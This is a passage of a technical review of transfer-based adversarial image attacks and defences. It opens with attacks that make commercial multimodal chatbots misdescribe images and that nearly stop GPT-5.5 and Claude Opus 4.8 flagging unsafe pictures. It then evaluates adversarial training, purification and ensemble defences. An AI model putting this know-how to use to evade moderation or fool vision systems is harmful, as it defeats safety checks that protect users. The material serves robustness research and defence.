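| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2 | 48.3 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6 | 50.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 52.2 | 79.7 |
| Average of these six | 39.7 | 46.2 | 81.4 |
| Average of all ten commercial chatbots | 36.2 | 44.0 | 77.1 |

Some of these are the smaller models in their families. The paper is also inconsistent about the Grok version, since its list of model identifiers names Grok 4.1 Fast. A separate test covered GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. O-Attack succeeded on 64% of images when GPT-5.5 answered without reasoning first and on 70% when it reasoned at high effort, so extra reasoning did not protect it.

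Nie and colleagues also asked these two models to identify unsafe pictures, such as those showing violence. On unaltered pictures, GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the unsafe ones and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 65.7%. After O-Attack, they flagged 9.1% and 1.0%. The models often justified their verdicts by describing a harmless scene. The test covered chatbots acting as moderators, so it doesn't show how dedicated moderation filters would perform.

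### What the surrogate count explains

Liu and colleagues concluded that researchers should use larger ensembles instead of designing intricate algorithms for a few surrogates. The results of O-Attack, which is such an algorithm, suggest otherwise. With a single surrogate, it averaged 60.0% on the six chatbots in the table, compared with 46.2% for FOA-Attack with three. Computing time doesn't explain the difference, because FOA-Attack took slightly longer per image. MPCAttack, another 2026 method, used five or six surrogates trained in several different ways and reached 69.7%.

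More surrogates still helped O-Attack. Going from one to three added 21 points, but adding a fourth raised the average only from 81.4% to 82.2%, perhaps because it had the same architecture as one of the first three. The last gain could also be chance, since the four-surrogate test seems to have used just 100 images, judging by the whole-number percentages for each chatbot.

O-Attack's ensemble is also effectively larger than its number of surrogates. Like Ghost Networks, it applies random dropout to each surrogate at every step, which makes it partly a virtual ensemble. Average success fell to 71.2% without the dropout and to 71.7% with fewer randomly cropped copies of the image per step. O-Attack's success with one surrogate therefore doesn't show that averaging over models is unnecessary.

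*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) makes a similar case for single surrogates, using an attack built on one CLIP model and tested on GPT-4, GPT-4o and the image-search services of Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD. In its comparison, every rival attack fooled a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, but only the new one fooled all the commercial systems, so success on a standard test model was evidently a poor predictor of success on these services.

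Nobody seems to have run O-Attack with a large, varied set of encoders like the twelve Liu and colleagues used. Doing so would show how much a big ensemble adds once the attack makes good use of each member. Comparing the published success rates can't show this, because Liu and colleagues used older chatbots, five simple targets and a more lenient rule for counting successes.

### What counts as success

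In Nie and colleagues' tests, each chatbot described both the altered image and the target picture, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a success. Under the scoring instructions, 0.5 to 0.7 is for descriptions of the same subject that differ in perspective or leave out details. O-Attack's average score on the six chatbots was 0.673, so in a typical success the chatbot identifies the target picture's subject but gets some of the scene wrong.

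In the paper's examples, some descriptions mixed the original image with the target. For a photograph of a motorboat whose target was a flock of sheep in a field, Claude described sheep peering out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. The chatbots' descriptions of other images sometimes mentioned signs of manipulation. Gemini called one image a "surreal, composite image" and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 called another "distorted, glitched", but both still named the target's main content. Liu and colleagues' stricter rule would have rejected such answers.

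Success falls as the threshold rises, and at the strictest settings it approaches zero on many models. M-Attack's own results also vary with the threshold. In one of its tests on GPT-4o, 85% of images succeeded by the judge's score. When measured by how many of the target's keywords appeared in the description, success ranged from 70% under the loosest requirement to 14% under the strictest.

But the judge does not seem to count unrelated descriptions as matches. Two weak attacks in Nie and colleagues' comparison averaged 2.1% and 0.6% on the ten commercial chatbots. These figures would be much higher if the judge often counted a description of the original photograph as a match for the target.

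The wording of the user's request matters less. In the Bard study, images that fooled Bard with one request for a description also fooled it with others. Nie and colleagues asked six chatbots specific questions about the original photographs, and O-Attack cut their average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. This drop measures how well the attack hides the original content, which an attack could do without making the chatbot describe the target.

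It remains uncertain how visible the changes are. Nie and colleagues call them imperceptible to people, but they measured the average size of the perturbation and report no test with human viewers. O-Attack's average on the six chatbots fell from 67.3% at a perturbation budget of 12/255 to 47.7% at 8/255. At the smallest budget, it still beat M-Attack's result at twice that budget.

### Later versions and the providers' response

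Results for M-Attack do not establish that newer chatbots resist old attacks better. The M-Attack paper claimed a success rate above 90% on OpenAI's models of early 2025, while Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% when they reran the attack on GPT-5.4. With Anthropic's models, however, the newer one had the higher rate, at 42.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the rerun compared with 17% for Claude 3.5 in one of the original tests. The two teams also did not necessarily use the same images or threshold.

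None of these comparisons isolates the effect of an update. That would require submitting the same adversarial images to successive versions of one chatbot, with the same request and the same judge. Nie and colleagues warn against applying results from one version to others in the same family, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. Even if an update defeats existing images, attackers can build new ones. On GPT-5.4, where M-Attack had become much less effective, O-Attack succeeded 77.2% of the time with the same surrogates.

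These papers report little response from the providers. Mao and colleagues told the companies about their experiment, and AWS and Baidu confirmed receipt, but the paper describes no fix. Nie and colleagues discuss the ethics of publishing their attack but mention no contact with the companies whose models they tested. The clearest sign of a working safeguard is still from 2023, when Bing Chat rejected 30% of the altered images but only 1% of the originals.

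## How well robust training and input cleaning withstand these attacks

A model's owner can try to resist transferred adversarial examples by training the model on attacked images or by cleaning each image before it reaches the model. At small perturbation budgets, both methods stop most adversarial images built on ordinary surrogates, even when the attacker uses several at once. They stop far fewer when the attacker's surrogate contains a similar defence, or when the budget rises to 16/255.

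### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

In adversarial training, the developer searches for a perturbation of each training image that comes close to maximizing the current model's loss within a size limit, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The method assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model and is constrained only by the size limit. If training succeeded perfectly, it would also stop transferred attacks, because the model would resist every perturbation within the limit, including those built on other models.

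Computing a strong attack for every image is slow, so early adversarial training on ImageNet used a single gradient step. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that this shortcut mostly hides the weakness. A single-step attack computed on an Inception v3 trained this way gave that network an error rate of 26.6%, while the same attack computed on an undefended Inception v4 gave the v3 an error rate of 36.3%. When the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient on the v3 itself, the error rose to 64.8%. Training had bent the loss so sharply around each image that the gradient there no longer pointed in a harmful direction. A transfer attack avoids this problem because its gradient comes from another model.

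### Training against other people's models

Ensemble adversarial training gets some of its adversarial images from other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network being trained can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradient. The table shows ImageNet error rates in percent, with an attack budget of 16/256. The last column gives the error rate under the worst of 20 attacks, which were built separately or together on three networks not used in training.

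| Network | Training | Clean images | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0 | 51.2 |
| | Single-step adversarial | 22.0 | 40.8 |
| | Ensemble, two fixed models | 23.6 | 34.0 |
| | Ensemble, three fixed models | 24.2 | 33.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6 | 44.4 |
| | Single-step adversarial | 19.8 | 34.5 |
| | Ensemble, two fixed models | 20.2 | 27.0 |

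Adding a third fixed model hardly helped, so most of the benefit came from using attacks that the network couldn't influence rather than from their variety.

Attacking all three held-out networks together was no more effective than attacking them separately. But the strongest attack in this test was the single-step FGSM, and none of the attacks used momentum. Later ensemble attacks did far better against adversarially trained models; Tang and colleagues, for example, reported 62.1% for SMER. Tramèr and colleagues prove only that the defence extends to future attackers who are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training.

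The defence also depends on keeping the weights private. The Inception-ResNet won the first development round of the 2017 contest with a score of 95.3%, and the team then published the model, so other entrants could attack it directly. The defence with the best worst-case performance in the contest fed randomly perturbed images to the same network.

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) assumes a more specific attacker, who can download every public model for the task and run known attacks on it, but can't train or fine-tune a network, see the victim's weights or training data, or search by sending the victim many queries. It trains one network on clean images and on PGD examples built on a few public models. The developer picks one model from each of four groups: ordinary models, models hardened against image corruptions such as blur, and two groups of adversarially trained models,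 one for each of two measures of perturbation size. On ImageNet, only one of the adversarially trained groups is used, because public models for the other are scarce.

They tested the result against 264 attacks, made by running 11 algorithms on each of 24 public models. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the attacked columns show accuracy under the most effective of the 264 attacks.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
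|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

By these figures, if a defender worries only about transfer attacks and considers every mistake equally bad, the adversarially trained ImageNet model makes fewer mistakes than the undefended one only when more than about 32% of incoming images carry the strongest attack. For PubDef, the threshold is about 3%.

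Surrogate ensembles did not break PubDef. On CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues built three ensembles with one model from each group and ran all 11 algorithms on each. The best of these 33 attacks left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy, while the best single-surrogate attack lowered it to 88.6%. This comparison favors the single surrogates, which had eight times as many chances to produce a strong attack. The ensembles also averaged logits, which can let ordinary networks outweigh robust ones, as the experiments with the common weakness attack suggested. Sitawarin and colleagues left that attack and AdaEA for future work.

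PubDef fails quickly against attacks outside its assumptions. A direct PGD attack reduces its accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries by Square Attack reduce it to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for an adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to the input raises PubDef's accuracy under Square Attack to 79.8% but lowers its clean accuracy to 88.9%. PubDef's assumptions also exclude attackers who fine-tune their surrogates, as LGV and the Bayesian method require.

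### Cleaning the image

Purification cleans the image before passing it to an unmodified classifier. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then recovers a clean image with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It works well against attackers who ignore the cleaning step, and it also hinders many who account for it, because computing a gradient through a long, random denoising process takes a lot of memory.

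That difficulty can make the defence look stronger than it is, much as the distorted gradient did in single-step adversarial training. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) evaluates 23 transfer attacks against 11 defences. It describes DiffPure as the state of the art against white-box attacks but finds it vulnerable to transfer attacks.

The July 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities by Wang and colleagues (not the benchmark team) shows that input cleaning can fail when the attacker accounts for it. They tested eight purifiers in front of an ordinary ResNet-50, with a budget of 4/255. PGD on the classifier alone produced errors on 6.0% of images cleaned by DiffPure, barely more than the 4.8% that DiffPure caused on unaltered images. They then computed the gradient through a stand-in purifier with only three denoising steps, averaging over five random runs. The error rate on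 DiffPure rose to 63.6%, and the average over the eight purifiers was 79.5%. At 16/255, the attack succeeded on every image against every purifier.

The stand-in purifier had to be similar enough to the victim's. With a simple blurring filter as the stand-in, the attack had a success rate of only 7.4% against DiffPure. The test also gave the attacker a large advantage, because the surrogate and the victim used the same ResNet-50 classifier. This isolated transfer between purifiers, as the study intended, but an attacker facing a commercial service would also have to guess the classifier.

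### How much of a 43.4% success rate is the attack's doing

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier and DiffPure with a budget of 16/255. Images built on four averaged convolutional surrogates scored 43.4% and 20.6%. These rates include images the victims would have misread anyway. If the victim misreads a share $c$ of clean images and the attack fools a share $s$ of the others, the reported rate is

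$$\mathrm{ASR} = c + (1-c)\,s,$$

assuming that the clean mistakes remain mistakes.

For the adversarially trained classifier, $c$ is probably near 38%. The weakest of the benchmark's untargeted attacks scores 38.4% on it, and I-FGSM, which hardly transfers to any model, scores 39.7%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the PubDef comparison had a clean error of 37%. The estimates of $s$ in the table assume that $c$ is 38%. TIM smooths the gradient before each step, and DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better match the distribution of real images.

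| Attack | Surrogates | Adversarially trained, reported | Adversarially trained, estimated $s$ | DiffPure, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 39.7 | 3 | 8.7 |
| Momentum | ResNet-50 | 40.6 | 4 | 13.3 |
| Momentum, averaged | 4 convolutional | 43.4 | 9 | 20.6 |
| TIM | ResNet-50 | 41.7 | 6 | 32.3 |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 60.9 | 37 | 88.9 |
| DRA | ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 70.8 | 53 | 75.3 |

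The plain ensemble fools the adversarially trained model on only about one in eleven of the images that the model would otherwise get right, though this is still twice as many as a momentum attack on one surrogate. Correcting for clean errors, the images a model gets wrong without any attack, makes less difference for DiffPure, because the weakest attack on it scores just 8.4%. The ensemble's corrected success rate there is between 13% and 21%. The benchmark's averages over five defences, including the 50.4% for plain averaging, also contain clean errors.

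OPS and DRA show that neither robust training nor input cleaning is dependable against perturbations of up to 16/255, even when the attacker starts with a single network. TIM's result on DiffPure suggests that the type of perturbation can matter more than the number of surrogates. A smooth pattern probably survives denoising better than a fine-grained one.

Clean errors hardly affect targeted scores, since a model rarely outputs the attacker's label by accident. The plain ensemble's targeted score is 0.0% on both defences, but we can infer little about the defences from this because the same attack averaged only 0.6% on undefended transformers. OPS's targeted score of 45.2% on the adversarially trained model looks wrong, since no other targeted attack exceeds 0.3% on that model and OPS scores only 19.7% on an undefended VGG-16. The 45.2% is just above the model's clean error, as one would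 expect if the benchmark had counted any wrong label as a success in that case.

### Small budgets and matching surrogates

*RobustBlack* tested 13 attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the standard for robust ImageNet models. It counts an attack as successful if the victim's prediction changes, so the victim's errors on unmodified images don't inflate the rate. BASES, which used ten ordinary surrogates and feedback from the victim, changed 81.1% of an ordinary ResNet-50's predictions but only 2.8% of an adversarially trained one's. LGV's success rate fell from 90.1% on the ordinary model to 2.9% on the robust one. In a further test, apparently at 16/255, running the momentum attack for five times as many steps raised its success on the robust model only from 10.5% to 12.7%. Square Attack, which needs queries but no surrogates, reached 16.1% on the robust model at 4/255, well above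 every attack that used surrogates.

Newer robust models withstood attacks even better. Against a robust Swin-L, BASES succeeded 1.3% of the time. Adding robust surrogates raised its success rate to 12.6%, and the average gain across attacks and robust victims was about six percentage points. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the change to robust surrogates cut BASES's success rate from 81.1% to 17.9%. *RobustBlack* concludes that the surrogates' robustness should match the victim's. The Swin-L comparison exaggerates the effect of robustness alone, because one of the added surrogates was a smaller Swin from the same developers.

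The July study found similar results for adversarially trained victims. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the best of seven attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 2.2% of the time. PGD attacks transferred among four robust classifiers with different architectures 5.8% of the time on average, but even direct attacks on these classifiers succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. The study's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", fits its purifiers much better than its adversarially trained classifiers, although average transfer among the same four classifiers rose to 37.2% at 16/255.

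In PubDef's comparison, a transfer attack reduced an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 63.0% accuracy to 36.2%, a larger drop than these low rates would suggest. This was the strongest of 264 attacks, and half of the 24 public models were robust. One of those robust surrogates may have been closely related to the victim, or even the same network, since *RobustBlack* lists a similar accuracy, 35.0%, for a ResNet-50 from the same developers under direct attack at 4/255.

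Results for ordinary victims also depend on the perturbation budget. In the July study, PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time at 16/255, while *RobustBlack* found that robust surrogates made attacks less effective at 4/255. A robust surrogate may force the attack to alter larger, more meaningful features, which a small budget doesn't allow. The two studies used different attacks and models, so this explanation is a guess.

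Liu and colleagues found gains on defended models with 64 surrogates at 8/255, between these two budgets. Nobody seems to have tested a similarly large ensemble of robust models at 4/255. Such an ensemble would be a much harder test of adversarial training than any ensemble of ordinary models.

### Why the same attack gets different scores

Published attack success rates can differ by a factor of two even when the surrogate and budget are nominally the same. The benchmark and the July study both attacked ViTs from an ordinary ResNet-50 at 16/255, using images from the 2017 contest. MEF scored 68.4% in the benchmark and 33.8% in the July study, while OPS scored 90.6% and 65.0%. The July study used only images that the undefended classifiers classified correctly, but errors on clean images alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

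Different weights are another possible cause. The benchmark team says that torchvision, a widely used library of trained models, has updated its ResNets with training that makes them more robust, and recommends using the new versions. "ResNet-50" can therefore refer to networks that differ in how easily they are fooled and how well they work as surrogates.

Rounding also matters, because many researchers pass the adversarial example to the victim as decimal numbers, while an image file stores whole brightness steps. In the benchmark's attacks, each of the ten iterations moves a value by 1.6 brightness steps, so a value could end up 4.8 steps from the original and be saved as 5. Rounding shifts a value by at most half a step, which is 3% of a budget of 16 steps but 12.5% of a budget of 4. The benchmark team advises saving images as PNG or JPG before testing. PNG only rounds the values, but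 JPG also discards fine detail and is one of the purifiers in the July study. At a low quality setting, it cut the success of PGD on the shared classifier from 100% to 19.4%.

Comparisons between attacks also need equal computing time. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* found that under fair settings, the early diverse-inputs method beat every later attack of the same type. But in the 2026 benchmark it ranks far below several of them, averaging 49.6% compared with BSR's 74.0%. Part of the disagreement may come from the number of transformed copies each attack uses. In the benchmark, DEM, which applies much the same resizing to several copies per step, averages 68.1%, so the extra gradients from those copies could account for up to three quarters of BSR's lead.

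## Whether aggregating many models protects a defender

Robust training and input cleaning protect one model at a time, while a defensive ensemble combines several models' answers. Voting removes mistakes that models make independently, but an attacker who optimises an image against a surrogate ensemble is looking for mistakes that models share.

### Five models and a vote

The defender's argument runs as follows:

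1. Each model misreads an image only rarely.
2. The models make their mistakes independently.
3. The system returns the label that most of the models chose.
4. The system is therefore wrong much less often than any one model.

If each of five models is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance that at least three are wrong is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

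The table applies this to ordinary mistakes and to an attack that fools each model nine times out of ten.

| Situation | One model wrong | Majority wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare mistakes, independent | 10% | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| Rare mistakes, always on the same images | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong attack, independent | 90% | 99% | 59% |

Taking a majority vote among several models may not help a defender if the models' errors aren't independent. If the errors are independent but each model is wrong more often than it is right, voting makes things worse, because it amplifies whichever outcome is already more likely.

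Even a small overlap in the models' errors can nearly double the error rate of a majority vote. Suppose five models are each wrong on 10% of images. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.86% of images. If 1% of images fool all five and the models fail independently on the rest, the majority is wrong on about 1.6%. Adding more models that are fooled by the same 1% of images cannot bring the error rate below 1%.

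A stricter defender could accept an image only when all five models agree. If the fooled models all give the same wrong label, the strong attack still gets through 59% of the time. The rule would also block 23% of legitimate images if each model independently rejected 5% of them.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Models can make correlated mistakes even if their developers never share anything, because some images are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all models of some population that misread image $x$. Two models drawn at random both fail on a random image with probability

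$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(x)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,\theta(x),$$

where $p$ is the average of $\theta(x)$. The product $p^2$, which the independence argument relies on, is correct only if every image is equally hard.

An attacker can use a surrogate ensemble to search for an altered image with a high $\theta(x)$, testing how many of the surrogates each candidate fools. If the defender's models come from the same population as the surrogates, enlarging the defensive ensemble only makes its vote follow the population's majority more closely. This helps the defender when $\theta(x)$ is below one half and the attacker when it is above. However, if the fooled models choose different wrong labels, the correct label can still win with fewer than half the votes.

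Combining models can give a defender little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve digit classifiers, a perturbation computed on just one of them fooled the combination almost as often as one computed on all twelve.

### Combining defences that are weak alone

A defender might expect better from components that work in different ways. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three such combinations against an attacker who knew everything about them:

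- Feature squeezing classifies the original image, a copy with fewer brightness levels and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three predictions differ too much.
- "Specialists+1" combines one classifier for all the classes with specialists that each know only some of them. For ten digits that makes 21 classifiers.
- The last combination joins three detectors from unrelated papers and rejects an image if any of the three objects.

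The attacks treated each combination as one large model. Against the specialists, for example, He and colleagues added up the losses of every classifier whose classes included the target label, then lowered the sum. The attacks broke all three combinations. The table gives the average distortion, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

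| Defence | Dataset | No defence | Strongest component | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On CIFAR-10, the three detectors forced the attacker to use 60% more distortion, but the resulting distortion of 0.18 is still a typical change of less than one brightness step per value. It is less clear that the distortion is small for the digits. He et al. call a distortion of 4.76 very small, although it amounts to a root-mean-square change of 43 steps out of 255.

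These are the smallest distortions the attacks found, which may not be the smallest possible. On CIFAR-10, beating the whole squeezing system took less distortion than beating its colour reduction alone. An image that beats the whole system must nearly always fool that component too, so the attack on the component evidently missed smaller distortions that would have worked. The 81% rise for the specialists may also overstate their value, because the baseline of 1.38 seems to come from an untargeted attack, while the attack on the specialists had to produce a chosen label.

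Warren He and colleagues suspected that transfer was making the attacker's job easier, so they built images to fool one detector at a time and tested them on the other two. Images built to fool Metzen and colleagues' detector also fooled the other two 51% and 92% of the time. Images built to fool Feinman and colleagues' detector fooled the others only 21% and 18% of the time, so the detectors had partly different weaknesses. An attacker who optimised against all three could still fool the combination.

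*ATHENA* (2020) argues that such combinations are too small. It trains each of its weak defences on a differently transformed copy of the data. It reports that a set of two or three transformations that works against every attack is hard to find, but suggests that many varied ones can compensate for one another. This answers He and colleagues' choice of combinations more than their method, since an attacker with the weights can still add up the losses when there are fifty of them.

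Some defenders pick one defence at random for each image instead of combining several. Wang and colleagues' July 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities warns that this fails if the candidates have the same weak spots. A system that chose at random among the eight purifiers they attacked would be fooled about 80% of the time, because the attack's expected success rate against a random choice is its average across all eight. They conclude that developers should treat diversity of vulnerabilities as a security goal in its own right.

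### Training models to fail differently

Developers have tried to create that diversity during training. One early method, ADP, leaves the models free to agree on the correct label and makes them disagree about the others. If $f_m(x)$ is model $m$'s list of probabilities and $\bar f(x)$ is the ensemble's prediction, ADP minimises

$$\sum_m J_m(x,y) - \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\bar f(x)\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{Vol}^2\big(\{f_m^{\setminus y}(x)\}\big).$$

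The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is high when the ensemble spreads its probability over many labels. The last term removes the leading label from each model's list of probabilities, scales what remains to length 1, and measures the volume that the resulting vectors span, which is largest when they are at right angles to each other.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen published defences, including ADP, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. ADP's developers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that ran for only ten iterations and could change each pixel by up to 0.01, about 2.5 brightness steps. Tripling the step size cut the accuracy to 26%, and running 250 iterations cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack from new random starting points cut it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original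 along the decision boundary, cut it to 0%.

Two other ensembles among the thirteen did little better:

- An error-correcting ensemble gives each model a different task. Every model learns to sort the classes into two random groups, and the system returns the class whose pattern of group memberships best matches the outputs. Its reported accuracy of 57% fell to under 5% at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The original test had sent gradients through a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made them numerically unstable.
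- EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. PGD on the average of their probabilities left it with 1.5% accuracy at the same budget.

The attack on EMPIR pushed all three networks towards a wrong answer, although two would have been enough to decide the vote. Tramèr and colleagues stress that they were testing whether the original evaluations held up, and that some version of these techniques might still improve robustness.

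ADP encourages disagreement on clean images, which doesn't prevent a perturbation from moving every model to the same wrong label. GAL, another early method, instead trains the models to make the cosines between their gradients as low as possible. But Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that ordinary ImageNet classifiers already have nearly orthogonal gradients, and adversarial examples still transfer between these classifiers.

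Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, therefore tried to diversify the weaknesses themselves. (They are not the team behind the Selective Ensemble Attack.) Take two training images, $x$ and $x_s$, with labels $y$ and $y_s$. For model $j$, DVERGE looks for an image that stays close to $x_s$ but that the model processes as if it were $x$:

$$x'_j = \arg\min_{\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|h_j(z)-h_j(x)\|_2^2,$$

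where $h_j$ is the output of one of the model's hidden layers. A person sees $x_s$, while model $j$ probably answers $y$. DVERGE then trains every other model to give $x'_j$ the label $y_s$. The models take turns in both roles, so each learns to ignore the fragile features on which the others rely.

DVERGE differs from adversarial training, in which a model has to give up its fragile features to resist attacks on itself. A DVERGE model can keep its fragile features as long as the others use different ones, and Yang and colleagues say this preserves more accuracy on clean images. They tested ensembles of small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and report that attacks almost stopped transferring between members, and that adding members kept improving resistance to transfer attacks. They don't expect the individual models to withstand a direct attack, and suggest adding adversarial training to defend against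 one.

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) applied adversarial training to an ensemble, training three networks together on images designed to fool each network and their combined prediction. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this reduced the transfer of adversarial examples between the three networks and made the ensemble more robust.

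### What the TRS bounds imply

*TRS*, whose warning about orthogonal gradients came up earlier, gives the most developed theory of such ensembles. It bounds transfer between two models from below and from above. The lower bound, for an attack that usually works on the surrogate, has roughly the form

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge C - k\sqrt{1-\underline S},$$

where $\underline S$ is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients at any image, and $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. Similar gradients therefore guarantee some transfer. Dissimilar gradients only remove the guarantee, and transfer can still be high. The smoother the models, the more closely the bound ties transfer to gradient similarity.

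A defender needs the upper bound. Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, derive a version for untargeted attacks in which each model $m$ has its own constants:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \sum_{m}\frac{\xi_m}{\ell_m-\epsilon B_m\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar S}{2}}\Big)-\sigma_m\epsilon^2}.$$

The sum runs over the surrogate and the victim. $\xi_m$ is model $m$'s average loss on clean images, $\ell_m$ the lowest loss it gives any wrong label, $B_m$ the largest size of its gradient and $\sigma_m$ the highest curvature of its loss. $\bar S$ is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients, and $\epsilon$ is the maximum overall length of the perturbation. The bound applies only if $\epsilon$ is small enough to keep both denominators positive.

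Gradient diversity has little effect in this formula. Going from identical gradients ($\bar S=1$) to orthogonal ones ($\bar S=0$) lowers the large bracket from 2 to 1.71, or by 15%. Halving the size of the gradients would lower the whole middle term by 50%. The bound also covers two identical models, where it shows only that a smooth enough model is hard to fool at all. Much of the protection it implies comes from making each model robust by itself.

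*TRS* therefore trains for both properties, penalising similar gradients and rough losses. In its own tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it outperformed six other ensemble defences, including ADP, GAL and DVERGE, against eight direct attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' study came out before DVERGE and TRS, so it tested neither. But ADP also looked strong in its developers' own tests, as did the ensemble defence in the next example, even after those lessons were well known.

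### An ensemble inside one network

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an ensemble that needs only one network in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). It stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, attaches a small classifier to each of several layers and combines their logits by a rule called CrossMax:

1. Subtract from each layer's logits the highest logit in that layer.
2. Subtract from each class's results the highest result that any layer gave it.
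3. For each class, return the third-highest remaining value.

A class therefore can't win just because one or two layers score it highly. The defence needed no adversarial training, kept about 90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and scored well against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Attacks on it also produced perturbations that looked like the target class, as attacks on robust models often do.

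In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reran the public code with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the remaining accuracy, in percent, as they improved the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6 | 22.2 |
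| Same, averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The largest single gain on CIFAR-10 before the final round of tuning came from a kind of transfer attack. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version and submitted the resulting images to the real defence. The weaknesses were still there, but CrossMax had been hiding gradients useful for finding them, probably because each class's result depends on only a few layers at a time and those layers change as the image changes. The tests used only 100 images, but chance can't explain a fall in accuracy from about 62% to 11%.

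The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong because a bug let the perturbations grow to as much as ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program. The layers of one network are about as far from independent as the members of an ensemble can be, so the result is stronger evidence against hiding gradients than against combining different models.

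### Votes that come with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing is a form of voting that attackers can't break in this way. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, a thousand for example, classifies each copy with the same network and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p>\tfrac12$ of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, no perturbation shorter than

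$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and length is again the square root of the summed squares. Because the system estimates $p$ from a finite sample, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

The guarantee works because the system draws the noise after the attacker has submitted the image. The noisy copies of the clean image and of the altered one come from overlapping distributions, and a small perturbation can't move enough of the distribution across a decision boundary to change the vote. Errors in the votes are independent because the noise is drawn separately for each copy, but one network casts every vote, so the guarantee doesn't depend on diversity among models.

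It also covers only small perturbations. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the protected length is 0.32. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 6.1, 19 times the protected length. And the system needs a thousand classifications per image.

If three of five models are each guaranteed to classify an image correctly under any perturbation up to a given size, a majority vote of all five has the same guarantee. The models don't need to fail independently, but most of them must already be robust. If the members are fragile, the defender would have to prove that no single perturbation fools three of them at once, which is much harder than showing by measurement that few adversarial examples transfer between pairs of models.

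### Ensembles the attacker can't inspect

Nearly all of these tests gave the attacker the defender's weights. A claim of general robustness should be tested this way, but a company that keeps its models private may care only about attacks built on other models. Tramèr and colleagues remark that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. So an ensemble that fails against a direct attack might still resist most transferred images.

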